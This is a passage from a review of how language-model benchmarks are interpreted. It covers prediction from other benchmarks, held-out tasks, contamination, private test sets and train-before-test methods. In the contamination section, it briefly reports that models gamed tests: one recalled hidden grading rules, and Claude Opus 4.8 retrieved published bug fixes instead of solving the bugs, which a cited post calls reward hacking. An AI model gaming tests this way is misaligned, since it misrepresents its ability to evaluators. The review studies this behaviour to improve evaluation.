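Their claim that two factors largely determine a model's scores has uneven support. The better evidence is that predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps, but those parts are tiny. One has ten benchmarks and seven models, and two factors would describe the scores of almost any seven models fairly well.

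*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends this approach by representing each model with the content of its answers instead of its scores, which makes it possible to use data from models that answered different questions. The paper proves that this method needs no more new questions than methods that rely only on questions the models have in common.

### One number for everything

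*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, summarises each model's capability as a single number. It uses the benchmarks that models share to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, then A and C can be compared through B even though they share no benchmark. This makes it possible to compare models from different years, which are seldom tested on the same benchmarks. The estimated capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the method used no dates. Epoch AI publishes a summary of the same kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

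A single number for general capability can predict a model's score on any benchmark whose difficulty is known, but not whether the model will be unusually good at one thing and bad at another. Greg Burnham analysed Epoch's index and, after allowing for general capability, found a second pattern specific to one developer's models (cited in Zeng and Papailiopoulos).

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much information is lost when a model's results are summarised in a single number. The data come from a leaderboard whose operator tests all models in the same way. They cover 96 model configurations, each scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of these are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step jobs that use tools. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. The simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the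 variation in scores, and three factors explained 81%.

Using three factors improved predictions by a small but statistically clear amount with the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well, it made predictions worse. Zhu's index is an average, not the Epoch index itself, so the 77% is only a rough guide to how the Epoch index would do. The 77% may also overstate how well a single number predicts, because three of the eleven predictors were always other economic benchmarks. Zhu did not try to predict all four economic benchmarks from the eight academic ones alone.

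Zhu also tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, as they should if they measure a distinct ability. They did not meet the criterion Zhu had fixed in advance. The results are compatible because, with 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite large to be distinguished from chance, but a much smaller one can still improve predictions. One index is nearly as good as the separate scores for a buyer who wants to know which models are generally stronger, but a buyer choosing a model for a particular job should look at the separate scores.

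### Models unlike those already tested

All these methods assume that the new model resembles the old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors for models with no close counterpart in their table, and for new models when the table contained only much older ones. They note that *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) similarly concluded that predictions are reliable only if the new model performs much like the models used to fit the method. This is a serious limitation because people most want forecasts for a model that is better than all the others.

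Item response theory shows why. If every earlier model failed an item, we can't tell from the data whether its difficulty is 5 or 50. Krumdick and colleagues' method predicts failure on such items. A new model that can solve many of them will do better than predicted, and the error will be largest on the hardest tasks.

Kearns tested this kind of extrapolation on the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the held-out task's scores using the lowest 80% of the scores, and predicted the top 20%. Kearns compared three methods: one that uses only model size, observational scaling laws, and Kearns's structured capabilities model. In the structured model, size influences several hidden capabilities, which influence the scores. Each task also has its own error term, so that a badly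 worded task does not distort the estimated capabilities.

| Method | Mean squared error, lower 80% | Mean squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Model size only | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Both methods that used results on other tasks predicted much better than the one that used only model size. Every method did worse on the best models than on the models used to fit it. The structured model's advantage over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), though the thesis presents it as the more accurate predictor. Most of that advantage comes from one task, on working out when a person could have been somewhere. Without that task, the two methods' errors on the top 20% of models would be 0.89 and 0.99 (errors are on a transformed scale, not in percentage points).

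### Rankings hold up better than scores

Predictions can also fail because the conditions change. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict its score on the whole benchmark, using eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Each test fitted the predictions to one set of agents and applied them to others. The table gives results for the best way of choosing tasks on each benchmark. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain.

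| Agents to predict | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from all the others | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents with a scaffold not seen before | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The rankings stayed accurate while the predicted scores got much worse. Suppose, for example, that the method predicts scores of 30, 40 and 50 for three agents, but a better scaffold raises the true scores to 45, 55 and 65. The predicted ranking is perfect, but R² is −2.4, much worse than the 0 obtained by predicting the average true score for every agent.

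A change of scaffold cannot be the whole explanation, because R² was lowest for random groups of agents, where no scaffold was deliberately left out. Most of the benchmarks have only 13 to 38 agents, so a random fifth contains only a few, and R² is unstable in such small groups. The selected tasks also count towards the full score they are used to predict, which favours the rankings.

Ndzomga recommends running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which are roughly the most informative tasks according to item response theory. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' rankings. It didn't work for SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks met that criterion.

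These stable rankings are of agents, meaning models together with their scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues found, using generalizability theory, that a different scaffold can change which model looks best. The two results are compatible because each agent in Ndzomga's tests used the same scaffold for the selected tasks as for the whole benchmark.

### Do tests of the same ability predict each other?

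If benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, a test of social common sense should predict performance on other social tasks better than a test of physical common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this on 23 open models from six families. They compared scores on four well-known commonsense benchmarks with scores on eight other tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm, following a conversation about time, and tracking a character's false beliefs.

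The benchmarks predicted only a few of these tasks well. In the most practical test, the researchers fitted a prediction to five families of models and applied it to the sixth. Adding commonsense scores to model size and general test scores helped most on false beliefs, where R² rose from −0.28 to 0.48, and on a task about the physical plausibility of short stories, where it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For sarcasm and a test of emotions in workplace and social situations, predictions remained worse than guessing the average. The three best models on a commonsense benchmark were often not the best on the other tasks, and a model's rank shifted by six places on average.

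Using a benchmark from the same domain as the task did not reliably improve predictions either. Overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks in their own domain than with tasks in other domains. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and general test scores, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and another task remained statistically significant.

Noise may explain part of this failure. The test of emotions has only 31 items, so a model's score on it can easily be off by 15 points by chance, and 23 models are few for an analysis with so many controls. The study therefore cannot rule out that the benchmarks measure something specific to common sense. But a correlation between two benchmarks is not enough to show that they do, because almost any two benchmarks correlate.

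Revising the benchmarks did not make them better predictors of results on other tasks. The study included revised versions of all four, with faulty items removed or sentences reworded. The models ranked much the same on three of the revisions as on the originals. The ranking changed on the fourth, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, and its correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original, perhaps because the paraphrasing removed something the original shared with that task.

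### What a common factor describes

A dominant common factor summarises how models differ from one another. It does not show that each model has a general intelligence, because such differences can form a pattern across many models without any single mechanism within them.

Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Height is a useful predictor of vocabulary in that group, but making a child taller would not enlarge the child's vocabulary, and the correlation would be much weaker among children of exactly the same age. Similarly, larger models could become better at mathematics and at history through entirely separate computations. The two scores would still rise together across models, and a factor analysis would find one strong factor.

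A model's size and release date seem to account for part of the factor. In Kearns's data, the first factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was clearly related to the number of parameters. In Zhu's more recent data, the figure was 74.5%, and a curve based only on release date explained half of the variation in the factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no change. Neither result proves that size or date causes the correlations, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways.

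The number of factors also depends on the collection of models and on the analyst's rule for counting. Zhu found one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two, Krumdick and colleagues three, and Kearns five, and Zhu cites another study that found eight. This variation is normal for summaries of different tables, but would be strange if the factors were parts of the models. A factor may even reflect how developers train models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work that links their second factor to how much a model had been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

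Results on some tasks can predict results on others even if the tasks don't share a mechanism, as long as the new model differs from the others in the usual ways. The predictions become unreliable when someone changes one ability on its own. Suppose a developer trains a model heavily on mathematics problems, and an evaluator then estimates its general ability from a test with many mathematics items. The estimate will go up, and so will the predicted reading score, even if the model reads no better.

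## What does success on held-out tasks show?

Forecasts from other tasks can fail, so evaluators also test general claims directly. They keep some tasks out of training, prompt design and model fitting, then test the model on them. What a good result shows depends on how the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks, and on whether the evaluator actually kept them out.

### What evaluators hold out

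| Held out | Generalisation tested | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Items of a training task | New questions of the same task | Every other task |
| Whole tasks | New tasks, some of them close to training tasks | Tasks with no close relative in training |
| Groups of similar tasks | New types of task | Unfamiliar subjects and tools |
| Domains | New subjects or environments | Domains less like the training ones |
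| Everything after a date | Material newer than the training data | Whether that material demands anything new |
| A privately kept set | Questions the model has not seen | Kinds of task not in the set |

Suppose a developer trains a model on small Boolean expressions, date puzzles and questions about tables. A test on fresh Boolean expressions covers only new items. A test on simplifying Boolean expressions covers a new task, but one very close to a training task. To learn how the model does on new types of task, the developer would have to remove everything to do with logic from training and then test on logic.

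Using only recent or private questions makes it less likely that the model has seen them in training, but doesn't make the tasks more varied. Recent questions also stop being a reliable hold-out over time, because later models may train on them. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses questions that their creator kept private until publication and compares models with different training cut-off dates to look for leaks.

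### Instruction tuning and the choice of groups

Researchers studied held-out tasks closely when they developed instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new ones. In 2021, Google researchers sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups to build and test a model called FLAN. They tested the model on one group after training it on the others. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without worked examples in either model's prompt, and training on more groups improved its results on held-out groups. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training made results on held-out tasks worse.

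T0, from the same year, held out four types of task, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) collected over 1,600 tasks of 76 types and held out 12 types, containing 154 tasks. Adding training tasks kept improving results on the held-out tasks, but adding more examples of each training task made little difference beyond about 64.

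These conclusions depend on how the researchers grouped the tasks. Judging whether two sentences mean the same is useful practice for judging whether one follows from the other. The FLAN team therefore removed paraphrase tasks from training when they tested inference between sentences. The T0 team left them in, so success on inference is weaker evidence of generalisation for T0 than for FLAN. All these studies also held the tasks out only from instruction tuning. The underlying models had already been trained on huge amounts of web text, which may have included similar tasks.

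### Transfer after reinforcement learning

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

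The model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in, but only 3 points in the other four. The result depended heavily on what was held out. When the model trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17% to 78%. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that training had made the model a much better agent in general.

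The small average gain in other environments combines large gains and losses. Training on search raised the shopping score from 29% to 47%, perhaps because both tasks involve writing queries and picking out details from the results. Training in the grid world lowered the shopping score to 10%. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to rely on the list of valid actions that the grid world provides at every step.

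*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87% on average in the domains the training covered and fell by 3.19% elsewhere. Individual models varied widely, and one gained 30% in its training domain but lost 23% outside it. In the paper's own training experiments, gains in mathematics carried over to coding and vice versa, but not to law, finance or medicine.

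Other results are more encouraging. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on games improved its performance on algebra by 21.8%, and training on logic improved its performance on graph tasks by 9.1%. These tasks all have exact, checkable answers, so the gains are consistent with Hu and colleagues' findings for mathematics and coding. But *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites a study in which reinforcement learning on mathematics alone helped in a wide range of domains.

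Varied training seems to help, as it did for FLAN. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to almost 2,000, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

Evaluators cannot easily tell by looking how far a held-out task is from the training tasks. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped agents in a simulated science laboratory more than training in a realistic household did. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard held-out benchmarks for agents often use tasks very similar to the training ones. For commercial models, outsiders often cannot know whether a task was held out at all, because developers seldom publish a full list of training tasks.

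### What a perfect record proves

Suppose an evaluator draws k held-out tasks independently from a class, and the model passes every one, where passing means reaching a score fixed in advance. If the model would fail a share f of the class, its chance of passing all k is (1 − f)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Tasks passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the share of the class that fails |
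|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a model passes all k tasks, and k is more than about 20, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate across the class is close to 3/k. With only five tasks, a perfect score is compatible with failing almost half the class. One failure in 30 tasks raises the bound from 10% to 15%.

The formula assumes independent draws. If 30 tasks come from six families and the model passes or fails each family as a whole, the evaluator has effectively made only six draws, and the bound is 39%. The same applies to instruction tuning, where the bound would have been 53% even if T0 had passed all four of its held-out task types and those types had been a random sample.

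### Leaked questions and answers

Contamination undermines a held-out test because a model that has seen the answers may be recalling them. Contamination has been common for years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites developers' checks that flagged as contaminated over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3 and over 16% of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for Llama 2.

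*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence from four base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced a typo from the original.

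The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and reference answer, ignoring capitals and spacing. By that standard, ERNIE reproduced 96% of the items in HumanEval and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval items and none from OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of the four models.

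The adjusted score underestimates ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On HumanEval, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to under 4%, which can hardly reflect its true programming ability. A low leak count does not show that a benchmark is uncontaminated, because a model may have trained on a question without being able to recite it.

Agents can also recall how a task is graded. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden grading program checks them. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. An AI judge found such hidden rules in the model's ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

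An agent with internet access may find the answer during the test, even if its training data didn't contain it. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when the evaluators hid the projects' histories and restricted internet access.

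### Near-duplicates

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for matching text. This misses semantic duplicates, which state the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and of 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

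They then tested how such duplicates affect held-out results. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves of 125 items and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of the first half. Accuracy on the second half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the first. Although the model had never trained on copies of the second half, its score there would have greatly overstated any general improvement in reasoning.

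Those duplicates made up all of the extra training. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed them into ordinary training data at about the rate they had estimated for the real corpus, which was four per test item in every 10,000 examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data.

It is less certain that the gains were confined to MuSR. Accuracy on another set of mysteries stayed at about 28%, but guessing gives 24%, so that test was probably too hard to show an improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, as one would expect if the model had become better at programming. On a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates did not help at all. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same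 domain, on which the model already does well above chance. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, the improvement is probably narrow.

### Repeated use

A held-out set becomes less informative each time someone uses it to choose a model or prompt, even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on five held-out tasks, and each version would fail 30% of tasks of that kind. Each version has a 17% chance of passing all five. If the versions succeed and fail independently, there is about a 97% chance that at least one passes all five, even though none is better than the others.

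To allow for this, the developer can divide the 5% in the formula by the number of versions. With 20 versions, the bound for a perfect record rises from 45% to 70% for five tasks, and from 10% to 18% for 30. As with prompts, it is usually better to test the winning version once on fresh tasks. The correction requires a full count of everything tried, and nobody can count all the choices developers have made after looking at a public leaderboard.

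The harm from reusing a test set varies. Years of tuning against the same ImageNet test set seem to have done little damage. But Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found that many little-known language models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on new questions similar to those in the test. This drop could come from repeated tuning or from leaked test questions.

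### Rebuilding a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. If a model had merely memorised GSM8K, it should do worse on GSM1k. This reasoning works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers compared them. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

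The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, solved more than half of the new problems.

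In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models.

The researchers also added irrelevant details to the problems. In one, a person picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% for one small model, and the researchers concluded that language models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

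Later work has weakened that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluated 20 open language models using a mixed-effects model that accounts for each question's difficulty. It found that many of the performance drops on GSM-Symbolic were statistically weak and that biases in the dataset explained part of them, although some models had specific weaknesses.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test of irrelevant details in March 2026. The original questions were not available, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged the added detail to be irrelevant in only 117 of them. Many of the rest were ambiguous, such as those with a second price that might or might not apply. GPT-4o and two newer models did much worse on the full set, but on the 117 they lost only 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The sample of 117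 was too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but large enough to rule out one of the size first reported. The large drops therefore probably came mostly from unclear questions.

The reply that strong models' scores dropped little is therefore convincing for school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drops may be small because leading developers filter their data more carefully, or because strong models have learned to solve such problems whether or not they also saw the answers. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

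But strong models do not always pass such tests. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark whose tasks, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports runs of both versions from November 2026, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. A comparison like the one Zhang and colleagues made, using people or models that had seen neither version, would help to show how much.

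| Comparison | What changed | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k, 2024 | Newly written problems | Up to 8%; little or none for leading models |
| GSM-Symbolic, 2024 | Names and numbers | Negligible for GPT-4o; larger for several small models |
| GSM-Symbolic with irrelevant details, 2024 | One added clause | Up to 65% |
| The same test, audited, 2026 | One clearly irrelevant clause | 0 to 2 points |
| MaxxBench, 2026 | Requirements or starting code | 13.3 and 15.8 points |

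### Private test sets

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes its rankings and a few examples but keeps the test private. Secrecy is incomplete for commercial models, because querying one over the internet sends the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues sent developers the GSM1k questions this way and trusted them not to train on them. They also finished some problems that they sent to nobody, in case the others leaked.

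In July 2026, NIST started AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on sequestered data, which NIST holds and model developers cannot see. Organisations can contribute an unpublished dataset with a task, and developers can volunteer models for testing. NIST (2026) plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to include hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains.

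The programme began with results from one model on three tests, which covered quantum devices, genomics and events in videos. Even if a model passed three independently drawn tasks, the upper bound on the share of the class it fails would be 63%. The programme's tasks are also not drawn at random, because NIST will choose early contributions partly by how easy they are to add. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect results to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tasks.

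When tasks are kept secret, outsiders cannot check them for wrong answers in the key, ambiguous wording or unfair grading, or judge which class of tasks the set represents. In the dispute over irrelevant details, for example, Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the questions in dispute, so critics had to write their own and could not check whether the originals had the same fault.

One compromise is to publish the test questions after a delay. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it. This lets outsiders check the questions, but only after people have used the results. Once the set is public, it also no longer works as a hold-out for new models. An independent auditor could inspect a private set sooner, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

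## What changes when models are trained or prompted for the test first?

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from learning the answers in advance, but developers can still train it on similar questions. A model trained on thousands of four-option questions will probably do better on a new four-option test than an equally knowledgeable model that was never trained on that format. Researchers call this advantage task familiarity. Unlike contamination, it does not require the model to have seen any of the test's questions. Developers prepare their models to different degrees, so differences in scores partly reflect differences in preparation.

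### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test in deciding how to train a model. Developers may add instructions and answers to the text a model first learns from, rewrite some of that text as questions, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which rates documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10% of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose giving every model the same preparation before the test.

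They tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention these practices. To allow for differences in scale, they fitted

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is the computation used to train the model, and c marks the point below which models score no better than chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal training computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

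The researchers then trained every model on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to almost nothing on both tests because the older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already received similar training.

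Newer models' lead over older ones depended on the format of the test. Evaluators normally run ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without showing the model the answer options. They check which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, newer and older models trained with equal computation did equally well on both tests. When the researchers listed the four options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Hiding the options on MMLU removed their lead. The newer models were apparently better at multiple choice without knowing more, and memorised test items would not easily explain a lead that disappears when the format changes.

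The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the older models may have caught up by learning school mathematics itself from the 600,000 problems they were trained on. If so, the newer models' original lead reflected a real difference in ability, even if it came from the same kind of training.

On some tests, the newer models kept most of their lead after the adjustment. The lead shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Either the extra training did not suit these tests well enough, or the newer models really were better at them.

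### The same training for every model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether equal preparation would also make different benchmarks agree about which models are best. They used 61 open models from six families, none with more than about 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. For each model and benchmark, they did the following:

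1. They took up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions and kept a separate set for validation.
2. They fine-tuned copies of the model on the training questions, using three different learning rates.
3. They kept the copy that did best on the validation questions.
4. They scored that copy on the test questions.

They then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52 for models as released and 0.76 after training, so on average two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between GSM8K and MathQA, the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

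The table of scores also became simpler after training, with the first principal component explaining 86% of the variation, up from 70%. This supports the earlier suggestion that some of the smaller factors in ordinary benchmark scores come from how developers train models.

The fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted recent ordinary text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78), so most of the order existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51.

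Much of the agreement, however, comes from comparing large models with small ones. The largest model had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the first component rises with training computation. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average tau was 0.19 before training for the test and 0.28 after. A tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank only 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Someone choosing among models of similar size still needs a benchmark close to the intended work.

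The choice of benchmarks may also have helped. The researchers left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with training. The results therefore apply to benchmarks on which training usually helps.

### Preparing a model without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and results can depend heavily on which other data evaluators use to train the model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

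Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model first attempts that question many times, and training rewards the correct attempts, which teaches it the format. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times. Training rewards the attempts that match its most common answer to that question, without using the real answers. Finally, the evaluator scores the model on the benchmark.

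Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 14 of 32 attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than five times. Its average score is 44%, and training that rewards the most common answer can push that score towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake. This second stage mostly makes the model give its usual answer more consistently, so it seems less likely to teach new skills than training on 600,000 mathematics problems would.

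The model has to produce a number on GSM8K and choose a letter on MathQA. Wang and Heckel found that the correlation between model rankings on the two benchmarks rose from 0.58 before test preparation to 0.91 after it. Rankings on GSM8K and a modified version of it agreed both before and after preparation.

Because the method trains models on the test questions, they might adapt to those particular questions. Wang and Heckel therefore trained several models on 250 of the MATH500 problems and tested them on the other 250. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so there was little overfitting to individual questions. This check does not test whether the models improved at mathematics outside MATH500. Spiesberger and colleagues also found equal gains on both halves of a benchmark, but those gains may have been narrow.

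Preparing all models the same way before testing changes how some training results look. Several groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, to reason better. Their published scores were on average 27 points higher than the base model's, but the gap nearly vanished after this preparation. Some of the original gap may be due to differences in testing, because the earlier scores came from several papers. The models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which were trained on a stronger model's output, kept their advantage, so the method can still show differences between models.

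Preparation also raised scores on a test of medical diagnosis, from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B. Another small model needed the single answered example. Without it, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because the second stage rewards any answer that the model gives consistently.

In one comparison, this method took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. This method does not suit tasks such as writing code, where agreement between attempts is a poor guide to correctness.

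### Which claim does each score support?

| How the evaluator prepares the model | What the score describes |
|---|---|
| No preparation | What users get from the model as released |
| The same worked examples in every prompt | What it does with light preparation |
| The same supervised training | What it does after adaptation with that data |
| Reinforcement learning on its own majority answers | What it can readily be brought to do, mostly with abilities it already has |

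A company that will use a model as released should look at its score without preparation for the test. If one model does better because it is familiar with the company's kind of task, the company benefits from that familiarity. Scores after training are only indirect evidence about the released model, but they are more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, or to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method did more than teach a format.

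To remove differences in format without teaching the skill, an evaluator should use training questions that share the test's format but not its content. Wang and Heckel criticise the training set that comes with MMLU because it consists largely of reading comprehension, whereas MMLU tests knowledge. That mismatch is useful here, because the questions give a model practice at multiple choice but teach it little of the law or chemistry on the test.

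Tests of whether a system can learn need training tasks that are relevant to the test but don't demonstrate the whole procedure. *GDPevo* (2026) gives AI agents five training tasks and five held-out tasks in the same business setting. It spreads the rules across the training tasks and combines them differently in the held-out ones. The paper warns that agents might improve just by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrated the whole procedure. If those tasks had nothing to do with the test, a lack of improvement would not show that the agent cannot learn.

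Giving models equal training doesn't necessarily make them equally prepared. Suppose one model has already practised on 100,000 multiple-choice questions and another on none. If each then trains on 1,000 more, the first will still have had far more practice. Its advantage disappears only if both models train until more practice no longer helps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state that they assume the models reach this point, and they take the fact that older models caught up as some evidence for the assumption.

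Models also respond differently to the same training. Several of the newer models became less accurate at the standard learning rate, so the researchers trained them at a tenth of that rate. A low score after training may therefore mean that the settings didn't suit the model. Evaluators can guard against this by trying several settings and publishing scores from before and after training.

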